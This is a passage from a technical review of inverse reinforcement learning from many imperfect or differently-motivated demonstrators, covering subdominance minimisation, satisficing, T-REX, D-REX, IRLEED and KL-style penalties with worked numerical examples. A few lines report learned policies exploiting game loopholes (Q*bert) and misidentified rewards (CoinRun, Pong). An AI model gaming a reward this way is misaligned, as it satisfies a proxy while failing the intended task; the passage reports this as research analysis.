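If the designer isn't sure whether more of a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Any change in that feature then makes one of the two worse, so the learner has to match the demonstrations on it.

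This lets us calculate what the directions are worth in the one-state example with equal shares:

- If the learner knows neither direction, it has to match the average and earns (0.5, 0.5).
- If it knows only that more of the first objective is good, it can keep the second at 0.5 and raise the first to 0.9. This relies on lexicographic tie-breaking, since v* is again zero.
- If it knows both directions, it takes the compromise and earns (0.83, 0.83).

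Assuming the wrong direction for an objective is worse than not knowing the direction. If less of the second objective were better, the compromise would worsen that objective by 1/3, while matching the average would do no harm.

### Comparing with every demonstration

The average is a poor reference point when some demonstrations are bad. Suppose a third person joins the two experts, supplies a third of the data and earns only (0.5, 0). The compromise dominates this person's behaviour, so the added demonstrations are little evidence about the best trade-off. But they move the average to (0.5, 0.33), which shifts the game's solution from the compromise to (0.86, 0.69), in favour of the first objective.

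Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, compare the learner with each demonstration separately. (Ziebart also led the earlier work on maximum-entropy IRL.) They work with costs, so lower is better. The learner's subdominance on feature k, relative to one demonstration, is

max( 0, αₖ · [ fₖ(learner) − fₖ(demonstration) ] + 1 )

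where fₖ is the total cost on that feature and αₖ is a positive slope. In the main version, they add this up over the features and average it over the demonstrations. It is zero only if the learner's cost is lower than the demonstration's by at least 1/αₖ, which is the margin. The margin makes the learner more likely to beat people whose demonstrations it hasn't seen. It also prevents a trivial solution, because without the 1 in the formula the learner could reduce the loss to zero by setting every slope to zero.

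A bad demonstration stops contributing to the subdominance once the learner beats it by more than the margin. Suppose there is a single feature and four demonstrations have costs of 10, 12, 14 and 40. A feature-matching learner would try to match the average, 19. A learner with a cost of 9 and a slope of 0.5 has a margin of 2. It beats the last three demonstrations by more than that, so their subdominance is zero and only the first contributes, with 0.5. If the worst cost were 400 instead of 40, the average would rise to 109 but the subdominance would stay the same.

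The demonstrations on or inside the margin are the support vectors, a term from the classification method that inspired this loss. They are the only ones that influence the solution. Ziebart and colleagues use this to predict performance on new demonstrations. If they remove a demonstration that is not a support vector and train again, the solution stays the same and still dominates the one they removed. On average, then, the learner should dominate at least a share

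1 − (number of support vectors) / (number of demonstrations)

of new demonstrations from the same population. With 30 support vectors among 200 demonstrations, this is 85 per cent.

The method is still a form of IRL, because it learns a weight for each cost. In each round, it plans the behaviour with the lowest weighted cost and finds the support vectors. It then adjusts the slopes and raises the weights on features where the behaviour still falls short. Since the weights stay positive, the planned behaviour is non-dominated as long as the planner finds a true optimum.

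Ziebart and colleagues prove that the weighted distance between the learner's feature totals and a demonstration's is the sum of two parts, one for the features on which the learner is worse and one for those on which it is better. Feature matching reduces both parts. Subdominance without a margin includes only the first part, so the learner can move any distance from a demonstration without penalty as long as every listed cost falls.

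### Two experts who cannot both lose

No policy dominates an expert who is already on the Pareto front. If the pool contains several such experts, any policy therefore has some subdominance, and training determines whose demonstrations the learned policy falls short of, and by how much.

We convert the one-state example to costs by subtracting each reward from 1. The table compares three policies on an equal mix of the two experts. The first subdominance column uses slopes of 1 and no margin, while the second includes the margin and uses the best slopes for each policy. For the last column, we assume every recording is slightly worse than its expert's ideal behaviour.

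| Policy | Costs per step | Subdominance, no margin | Subdominance with margin | Demonstrations dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 50% |
| Half A, half B in every run | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Always the compromise | (0.17, 0.17) | 0.17 | 1.20 | 0% |

The compromise has the lowest subdominance with or without the margin. Without the margin, the reason is simple. Compared with the first expert, a policy can fall short only on the first objective, and compared with the second expert only on the second. If the first expert supplies a share p of the data, the average subdominance is

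p · f₁ + (1 − p) · f₂

The experts' shares of the data thus act as preference weights. The compromise is again best for shares between 1/6 and 5/6, and outside that range the learner copies the majority expert. In Syed and Schapire's game, by contrast, the trade-off changes gradually with the shares. The third person from the earlier example makes no difference, because the compromise beats that person on both objectives.

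But the policies rank differently in the last column. Ziebart and colleagues call a policy superhuman to the extent that it dominates human demonstrations, and by this standard copying one expert scores 50 per cent and the compromise scores zero. They prove that minimising subdominance maximises the share of demonstrations the learner dominates, if the learner can also stretch each cost scale by any increasing function. In this example, a learner with this freedom would copy one expert. The simpler version finds the compromise because it measures how far a policy falls short, and the compromise falls slightly short of every expert.

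### People pointing at targets

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on people moving a computer cursor to a circle on the screen. Twenty people each performed 300 of these tasks, with 200 used for training and 100 for testing. The six costs were totals of squared position, velocity and acceleration, each measured along the line to the target and at right angles to it.

The subdominance method's learned movements dominated 78 per cent of the test demonstrations, compared with 50 per cent for maximum-entropy IRL with its learned cost fully optimised. Removing the slowest demonstrations from the training data raised the maximum-entropy figure to at most 72 per cent. It also gradually made the subdominance method worse on the original test data, because it removed support vectors that resembled the people in the test.

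This supports the claim that the method tolerates bad demonstrations without anyone having to identify them. It is weaker evidence about experts with different aims, because all 20 people were trying to reach a target and many of the differences between them probably came from errors or skill. If the pool had contained equal numbers of demonstrations from two experts at different points on the front, no policy could have dominated more than half of them.

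### Fairer decisions from unfair ones

Memarrast and colleagues applied subdominance to decisions about people. Accuracy conflicts with several definitions of fairness, and it is hard to agree on how much each should count, so they trained a classifier to beat existing decisions on all the measures at once.

The experiments used two standard datasets. The task in Adult is to predict whether a household earns more than $50,000 a year, and in COMPAS, whether someone will reoffend. The four costs were the error rate and the differences between groups in how often people receive a positive decision, how often decisions are right for people with the same true outcome, and how reliable the predictions are. For each dataset, an existing fairness algorithm produced 50 sets of decisions to serve as demonstrations. In half the experiments, the researchers first flipped 20 per cent of the labels and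 group memberships at random.

| Demonstrations | Share dominated by the subdominance classifier | Share dominated by the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 96% | 42% |
| Adult with noise | 100% | 86% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% |
| COMPAS with noise | 98% | 88% |

The first figure must be slightly too high, because Memarrast and colleagues also report that this classifier beat only 94 per cent of the demonstrations on the first group difference, and it cannot have beaten a larger share on all four measures together. On COMPAS without noise, two existing methods also dominated every demonstration, so those demonstrations, none of which came from human decision-makers, were easy to beat.

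Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes well-intentioned demonstrations. If the original decisions were deliberately unfair, a classifier could beat them on every measure and still be unfair. They also say that when people can agree on a particular trade-off, a method designed for it should do better.

### Good enough for the demonstrator

So far, this report has treated an expert as someone who pursues their own weighting well. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people often settle for something acceptable, which he called satisficing. In its model, each demonstrator has one or more aspirations, each consisting of weights on the costs and a threshold that the weighted total must stay below. The weights and thresholds are unknown and may differ between demonstrations,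 for example because someone is tired.

By their satisficing theorem, if the learner's run has zero subdominance relative to a demonstration, for some positive slopes, it meets every aspiration for a complete run that the demonstration met. Zero subdominance means that the learner's cost is no higher than the demonstration's on any feature. With non-negative weights, the learner's weighted total is also no higher, so it stays below any threshold that the demonstration was below. The learner therefore doesn't need to infer the weights or the threshold.

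The theorem cannot cover both experts in the one-state example, but its underlying idea may still apply. Suppose their weights on the two costs are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each expert then incurs a cost per step of 0.1 from their own behaviour, 0.17 from the compromise and 0.9 from the other expert's behaviour. If both would accept any cost below 0.2, the compromise satisfies both, while copying one expert satisfies only that expert. If both insist on their best option, the compromise satisfies neither.

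Shah and colleagues use subdominance as the penalty in reinforcement learning, without learning a cost function first. One version compares short segments of behaviour, so a demonstration with one good passage can still be useful. They trained the learner on 100 demonstrations from a mediocre artificial policy in each of five simulated tasks. The table shows results for the version that compares whole runs and trains in the simulator. Acceptability is how often the learner dominates a demonstration, divided by how often one random demonstration dominates another.

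| Task | Return of demonstrations | Return of AIRL | Return of GAIL | Return of subdominance method | Acceptability of AIRL | Acceptability of GAIL | Acceptability of subdominance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 116 | 15 | 200 | 198 | 0.09 | 2.24 | 2.64 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | −416 | 256 | 268 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| Hopper | 858 | 11 | 601 | 1,470 | 0.02 | 6.40 | 1.63 |
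| Half-cheetah | 686 | 768 | 1,595 | 1,591 | 1.12 | 3.99 | 1.93 |
| Walker | 891 | −3 | 489 | 1,688 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.44 |

The subdominance method was the only one in the table to beat the average demonstration on every task. It was also the only one whose acceptability was always above 1, although GAIL scored much higher on two tasks. On a lunar lander task with human demonstrations, it scored 193, compared with 173 for the human players and −197 for AIRL.

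The comparison with AIRL is less informative than it looks. If AIRL had matched the demonstrations, it would have earned about the same returns as they did, so returns such as −416 probably reflect failed training rather than the averaging problem. Shah and colleagues say they did little tuning, and they averaged the returns over only three random seeds. The demonstrations for each task also came from a single policy, so these experiments, too, involve demonstrations of uneven quality rather than experts with different aims.

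### What the list of costs leaves out

The guarantees in this approach cover only the listed features. The learner can improve on the demonstrations because it is free to depart from them, but that freedom also lets it do worse in ways the features don't measure. If the compromise were uncomfortable and nobody had listed comfort, the learner would still choose it.

Listing more features makes dominance harder to achieve. If a policy had a 0.9 probability of beating a demonstration on each feature, independently, it would beat the demonstration on all of four features 66 per cent of the time, but on all of twenty only 12 per cent of the time. Subdominance still works as a measure with many features, since it also counts near misses, but the guarantee of acceptability would cover few demonstrations.

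The learner could also work out the features itself. Shah and colleagues tried this with a small neural network trained on pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable demonstration. On the walker, the return rose from 1,688 to 2,592. On the lunar lander, acceptability measured on the original hand-written costs rose to 2.24, the highest of any method, but the return was −269, so a policy can do well on those costs and still fail at the task.

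Costs that add up over time make this kind of failure more likely, because a run that ends early accumulates less cost. Shah and colleagues give an example in which every state costs 10 until the agent succeeds. A demonstration that succeeds after four states costs 40, a slower success costs 60, and a failure after three states costs only 30, so minimizing cost favours the failure. Lower cost means better behaviour only among runs that finish the task. They therefore add a fixed cost for each step by which a run falls short of a chosen length. Choosing that length requires knowing how long the task should take.

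### The choice of units

The relative scale we choose for the objectives can also change the result. If we measure the second objective in units half as large, all its numbers double. With equal shares, Syed and Schapire's game then gives a policy that earns (0.86, 0.68) in the original units, instead of the compromise. This policy is still non-dominated and still beats the average on both objectives, but the change of units alone has altered the trade-off. Syed says that his results on lexicographic optimality make the algorithm particularly insensitive to units, but this example shows that the exact trade-off can still depend on them.

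Subdominance handles units better because the learner chooses the slopes. If a cost doubles, halving its slope leaves the subdominance unchanged, apart from a small penalty that Ziebart and colleagues place on large slopes. If the slopes were fixed, multiplying the second cost by ten in the one-state example without a margin would make the learner copy the second expert.

Tasks of different sizes cause a similar problem. Moving a cursor across the whole screen has a higher cost than moving it a short way, so long movements influence the learned weights too much. Ziebart and colleagues therefore divide each difference by the demonstration's cost, so that being 10 per cent worse counts the same on long and short movements.

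## Extrapolating from rankings while staying close to the data

Minimising subdominance can improve on the demonstrations only if someone has listed the costs. Rankings are easier to provide, because people can often tell which of two drives went better without being able to say why. The learner looks for a reward that scores better-ranked recordings higher, then optimises it to outperform the best recording if possible. The further the policy moves from the recordings, the more it relies on rewards for behaviour that nobody recorded, so many methods also keep it close to the data.

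### What bad demonstrations reveal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) proves with a small example that an expert's behaviour can fail to reveal large differences in reward. In driving terms, suppose three roads leave a junction and the expert always takes the first. Of the other two, one is slow and the other is flooded. A reward of 1 for the first road and 0 for the others explains the expert's behaviour perfectly but doesn't distinguish the slow road from the flooded one. Recordings of people who took each of the other roads, with the flooded one ranked lower, rule this reward out.

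Castro and colleagues sort demonstrators into ranks and look for reward weights w, of length at most 1, that separate neighbouring ranks as widely as possible. The margin between two neighbouring ranks is

the smallest value of w · μ(higher-ranked demonstrator) − w · μ(lower-ranked demonstrator)

and the method maximises the sum of these margins, with some allowance for demonstrators who end up on the wrong side. In a 16-by-16 room where even rows were better than odd ones, the best policy did not show the difference. Demonstrators of four ranks did, and the resulting policies had an advantage of at least 20 per cent over Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

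They also applied the method to GPS data from 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou, whom they ranked by how much of the day they spent without a passenger. This ranking makes sense if all drivers want passengers equally. A driver who avoids the airport because they hate queues would rank low because of that preference rather than a lack of skill. Castro wrote the paper in 2011 and posted it almost unchanged in 2019, with a preface saying that he would not submit it for review in that form.

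### T-REX and its pairwise loss

Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX, brought rankings to neural networks. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, add up the predicted rewards along a recording τ to get its score R(τ), and model the probability that recording j is better than recording i as

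exp R(τⱼ) / ( exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ) )

Training adjusts the network to maximise the sum of the logs of these probabilities over all pairs in which j ranks above i. T-REX gets more examples from few recordings by comparing short segments of them. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward. The loss doesn't measure how closely the policy matches the recordings, so the averaging argument no longer applies.

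The four-action example shows how this can improve on the best demonstration. Suppose the recordings contain A, B and idling, and someone ranks A and B above idling without comparing A with B. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two objectives, the loss for one-step recordings depends only on the weights θ₁ and θ₂, and training raises both equally. With both weights equal to θ, the compromise has the highest reward, 5θ/3, although nobody recorded or ranked it. If each action has its own reward instead, the loss doesn't include the compromise, so its reward stays at its initial value.

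Brown, Goo and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they took 12 demonstrations from successive stages of a reinforcement learning agent's training and ranked them by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, T-REX scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero it scored 0, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235.

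T-REX still worked when the ranking contained some mistakes. On a simulated hopping robot, it performed well with about 15 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order. When paid workers compared videos of the Atari demonstrations, their majority judgements matched the true scores in 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. But these demonstrations all came from an agent pursuing one score, so they differed in skill and not in aim.

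### D-REX: rankings made from noise

Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, or D-REX, removes the need for a person to rank anything. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proceed as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone with various amounts of noise. At noise level 0.25, for example, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
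3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more.
4. Train a reward on this ranking with T-REX and optimise it.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than a random policy and that more noise means worse behaviour. In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, the best of three training runs beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. On Q*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

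The paper also gives a condition that guarantees an improvement. The learned policy must beat the demonstrations if

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

Here ‖ε‖ is the largest error anywhere in the learned reward, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the feature expectations of the best policy and the learned one. The left-hand side is zero for an expert who is already optimal for their own reward, but it is positive for the pool of two experts if the true reward lies between theirs. With equal weights on the two objectives, the compromise scores 0.83 per step and the pool 0.5. Errors below 1/6 cannot change which action ranks first, so ε_Φ is zero and the condition holds. However, the error must stay below 1/6 for every action, including those that nobody took.

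In the original three-action example, a random policy earns (0.61, 0.61) per step, more than the pool's (0.5, 0.5), so adding noise improves both objectives. D-REX ranks noisier runs lower, which is backwards here, and a reward based on the two objectives and learned from this ranking puts the compromise last.

Adding idling reverses this result. Random behaviour then earns only (0.46, 0.46), so the ranking is correct, both weights become positive and the compromise comes first. If each action has a separate reward, D-REX fails with or without idling. The compromise and idling both become more common as noise increases, so D-REX penalises them equally.

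*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes the same general objection, that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. It also criticises D-REX for assuming that all demonstrations are of similar quality, and both methods for optimising a fixed reward, which can fail in states the demonstrations never reached.

### One ranking for several aims

A single ranking suits experts who share an aim but differ in skill. Experts with different aims would not agree on one. At weights (0.9, 0.1), the first expert prefers A to the compromise and the compromise to B, while the second has the opposite order. If we pool their answers, every pair splits evenly, so the pairwise loss is lowest when all three actions have equal rewards. The learner ends up with the uninformative constant reward that rankings were supposed to exclude.

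This happens because a ranking does not show how strongly each expert prefers one option to another. The first expert loses only 0.07 by switching from A to the compromise, whereas the second gains 0.73. If the experts answered less consistently when options were close in value, as in the model of comparisons described earlier, the proportion of answers favouring each option would reflect these differences. With η = 5, 70 per cent of the pooled answers would favour the compromise over A, and the fitted reward would rank the compromise first.

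Asking an outsider to rank the experts only selects one of them. If the outsider ranks A above B, the best-fitting weights of length 1 are (0.71, −0.71). With these weights, A scores 0.71, the compromise scores zero, and the second objective is penalised.

In *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025) tested noise-based methods on demonstrations in two different styles. One of these methods, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), fits an S-shaped curve of performance against noise and trains a reward to reproduce it. On the hopping robot, the correlation between SSRR's reward and the true reward was 0.93 for one style alone and 0.92 for the other, but only 0.58 when SSRR learned from both. D-REX gave the following returns on the merged data.

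| Task | Demonstrations | D-REX, merged data | REPRESENT, shared task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,393 | 1 | 1,692 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,208 | 3,149 | 3,540 |
| Double pendulum | 1,040 | 83 | 9,351 |

D-REX failed on two tasks but did well on the third, so mixed styles do not always prevent it from working. Xue and colleagues did not report its results for each style separately, which makes it hard to tell how much of the failure came from merging the styles.

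REPRESENT fits a noise curve for each style, then splits the rewards into a shared task part and a part for each style, much as FLAIR does. It requires each demonstration to be labelled with its style. In a test using human demonstrations of a robot arm moving a kettle, its policies for the two styles only slightly outperformed the demonstrators, with returns of −121.9 against −122.9 and −169.2 against −174.5. The policy trained on the shared task reward did better, at −106.5. All these tests use one true reward, so the demonstrators differed in style and skill but did not have to trade off competing objectives.

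### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

If nobody can supply a ranking, the learner may be able to estimate how good each demonstrator is. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this with a method called IRLEED. To avoid averaging mixed data, they model two ways in which a demonstrator can fall short. Demonstrator i acts on a biased version of the true reward,

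rᵢ = (θ + εᵢ) · f

where f is the list of features, θ the true weights and εᵢ the bias. The demonstrator also has a precision βᵢ. At high precision they nearly always choose the action that looks best to them, and at zero precision they choose at random.

IRLEED fits all these quantities by maximum likelihood. Each bias moves to match the features of that demonstrator's own data. The shared weights move in the direction

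sum over i of βᵢ · ( average features in i's data − features predicted for i )

so more precise demonstrators have more influence. A demonstrator's precision falls when the model's policy outperforms their recordings on the reward they seem to be pursuing.

The likelihood alone cannot separate the true reward from the biases. If we add any vector to θ and subtract it from every εᵢ, the predicted behaviour stays the same. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true θ is not the only maximiser. If nothing restricts the biases, every θ reaches the same maximum, and the estimated θ depends on how training starts or on a penalty that keeps the biases small.

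If training starts with all weights at zero, keeps all precisions at 1 and uses equal step sizes, θ changes by the sum of the changes in the biases. With two demonstrators, the final θ is a third of the sum of their fitted weights, so it points in the same direction as their average. For experts with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), IRLEED would therefore behave much like reward averaging and could find the compromise. But it would still treat each expert's priorities as a bias, and once it estimated precision, it would give more influence to the expert who acts more consistently, even though that expert's aims may be no more important than the other's.

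### Declaring how far each demonstrator falls short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), starts from the objection that rankings do not work for specialists who are equally good overall but at different things. Their approach has no model of human error. Someone declares an upper limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best policy, and the method keeps every reward that satisfies

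(best possible return) − (return of demonstrator k) ≤ εₖ, for every k

Each new demonstrator can remove rewards from this feasible set but never add any. If the limits are correct, the true reward stays in it.

They prove two guarantees. The first is useful when some mixture of the demonstrators is close to the truly optimal policy. The second holds even if no demonstrator is good, as long as their constraints together exclude every seriously wrong reward.

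A test on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts illustrates the second. Each demonstrator knew just one shortcut. Under the learned reward, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by only 0.043 with all 20. For a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because most demonstrators missed any given shortcut. In a second test, each demonstrator for a language model knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model of good behaviour ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum-entropy method.

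The paper's theoretical case against T-REX is weaker than it looks, because its example uses an incomplete ranking. The example has one demonstrator who always takes the best action, two mediocre ones who nearly always take the second-best, and a bad one who takes the worst. The ranking puts each of the first three above the bad one but doesn't compare the best demonstrator with the mediocre ones. T-REX's loss then gives all the reward to the second-best action. If the mediocre demonstrators take the best action 5 per cent of the time, adding the two missing comparisons makes the loss give all the reward to the best action instead.

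For experts with different aims, the difficulty lies in choosing a reward from the feasible set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues choose the one that gives the demonstrators the largest lead over a poor baseline policy, such as a random one. In the three-action example, with rewards that sum to 1, this lead is

(r_A + r_B)/6 − r_C/3

where r_C is the compromise's reward. The lead is largest when r_C is zero, whatever limits we declare. An optional penalty on actions that no demonstrator took works in the same direction. The method combines specialists well when each good action appears in somebody's recordings, as each shortcut did on the grid, but these rules count against an action that appears in none.

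### When the learned reward is wrong

All these methods optimise a reward in places where there is little data to constrain it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that optimising a wrong reward learned from comparisons drives the policy away from the data the reward was trained on. The policy then earns a high learned reward but a low true one. Irrelevant features correlated with success made the problem worse, as did errors in the comparisons and partially observed states.

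The video game CoinRun shows how an irrelevant feature can mislead a learner. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right and getting the coin look like the same goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses this case to explain how behaviour in training can fit a goal other than the one in the test. A ranking of training runs could not separate the two goals, since the better runs would go further right and get closer to the coin.

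T-REX's own results include similar problems. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, the learned reward had little relation to the true score for good play, yet the policy happened to score 32,346 by repeating a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The learned reward was also unreliable in Hero, and there the policy did not score well.

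### Different ways to stay close

A learner can limit this risk by staying near the data, but the effect depends on what it keeps close. Matching the pool's occupancy measure exactly brings back the average. Limiting the distance between rewards, as ParIRL does, sets no direct limit on behaviour. Between these extremes, the learner can optimise a reward minus a penalty for departing from the pooled policy. A common choice is

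maximise over π: E_π[r] − λ · KL(π, pool)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. In a problem with one state, the solution gives each action a probability proportional to

(its share of the pool) × exp(r / λ)

An action that never appears in the pool gets zero probability, however large its reward. If the experts never take the compromise, this penalty gives it zero probability, however weak the penalty is.

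If we use the forward KL divergence instead, the penalty is λ times the behavioural cloning loss, up to a constant. As before, it makes the policy cover everything the experts did, but it now allows actions the experts never took. If the pool is half A and half B and the reward is the sum of the objectives, the optimal policy chooses the compromise with probability 1 − 1.5λ, as long as this is positive.

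The table compares the two penalties in the three-action example, with this reward, when the compromise makes up 0 or 1 per cent of the pool.

| Strength λ | KL penalty, compromise absent from pool | KL penalty, 1% of pool | Cloning penalty, compromise absent from pool | Cloning penalty, 1% of pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 25% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 22% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 89% | 85% | 85% |

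Under the KL penalty, the policy never finds the compromise without recordings of it, but a few are enough for it to choose the compromise most of the time. This is a reason to keep rare behaviour in the pool. The cloning penalty hardly depends on whether anyone demonstrated the compromise.

Under either penalty, the effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the inferred reward, which IRL does not determine. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. At λ = 0.2, doubling the rewards would raise the compromise's probability from 22 to 89 per cent under the KL penalty.

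The cloning penalty is also more dangerous when the reward is wrong. Suppose crashing is another unrecorded action, and the learned reward mistakenly gives it 2, compared with 1.67 for the compromise. At λ = 0.2, the policy would crash 80 per cent of the time. The KL penalty would prevent this, but only by ruling out every action absent from the pool. Neither penalty can separate good new actions from bad ones, because the data include neither. Separating them requires a more reliable reward or a trial in the environment.

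With more than one state, small changes in actions can add up to a large change in occupancy. In the two-state world, the clone leaves state 1 with probability 1/11 at each step. Doubling this to 2/11 gives a KL divergence of only 0.04 in that state, but cuts the discounted time there from 5.5 steps to 3.8. A penalty on differences in occupancy would account for the whole shift, but a penalty on differences in actions can allow a large departure from the experts' behaviour. This is a risk if the learned reward is unreliable in the states where the policy now spends its time.

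### Demonstrations that do not suit the user

Staying close to the whole pool also makes little sense for a user who shares one expert's priorities. Offline multi-objective reinforcement learning has this problem even when the recordings include the true rewards for each objective. The learner can score actions for any preference weights, but it cannot try those actions in the environment, so it relies on a penalty to stay near recorded behaviour, some of which comes from experts with quite different weights.

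For example, suppose a user has weights (0.9, 0.1), the pool contains equal numbers of A and B demonstrations, and the cloning penalty has λ = 0.2. A scores 0.9 and B only 0.1, yet the policy still takes B 11 per cent of the time because the penalty discourages it from departing from any demonstration in the pool. One remedy is to filter out demonstrations that score badly under the user's weights, which here removes the second expert's data and makes the policy always take A. A gentler remedy is to give those demonstrations less weight. At a tenth of their original weight, B's probability falls to about 2 per cent.

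Filtering works well here because one expert wants nearly the same thing as the user. For a user with equal weights, A and B both score 0.5, so there is no reason to keep one expert's data over the other's. If the learner keeps both, the KL penalty still rules out the compromise, while the cloning penalty lets the learner choose it 40 per cent of the time. A strict filter would drop both experts' data and leave the learner with none to stay close to.
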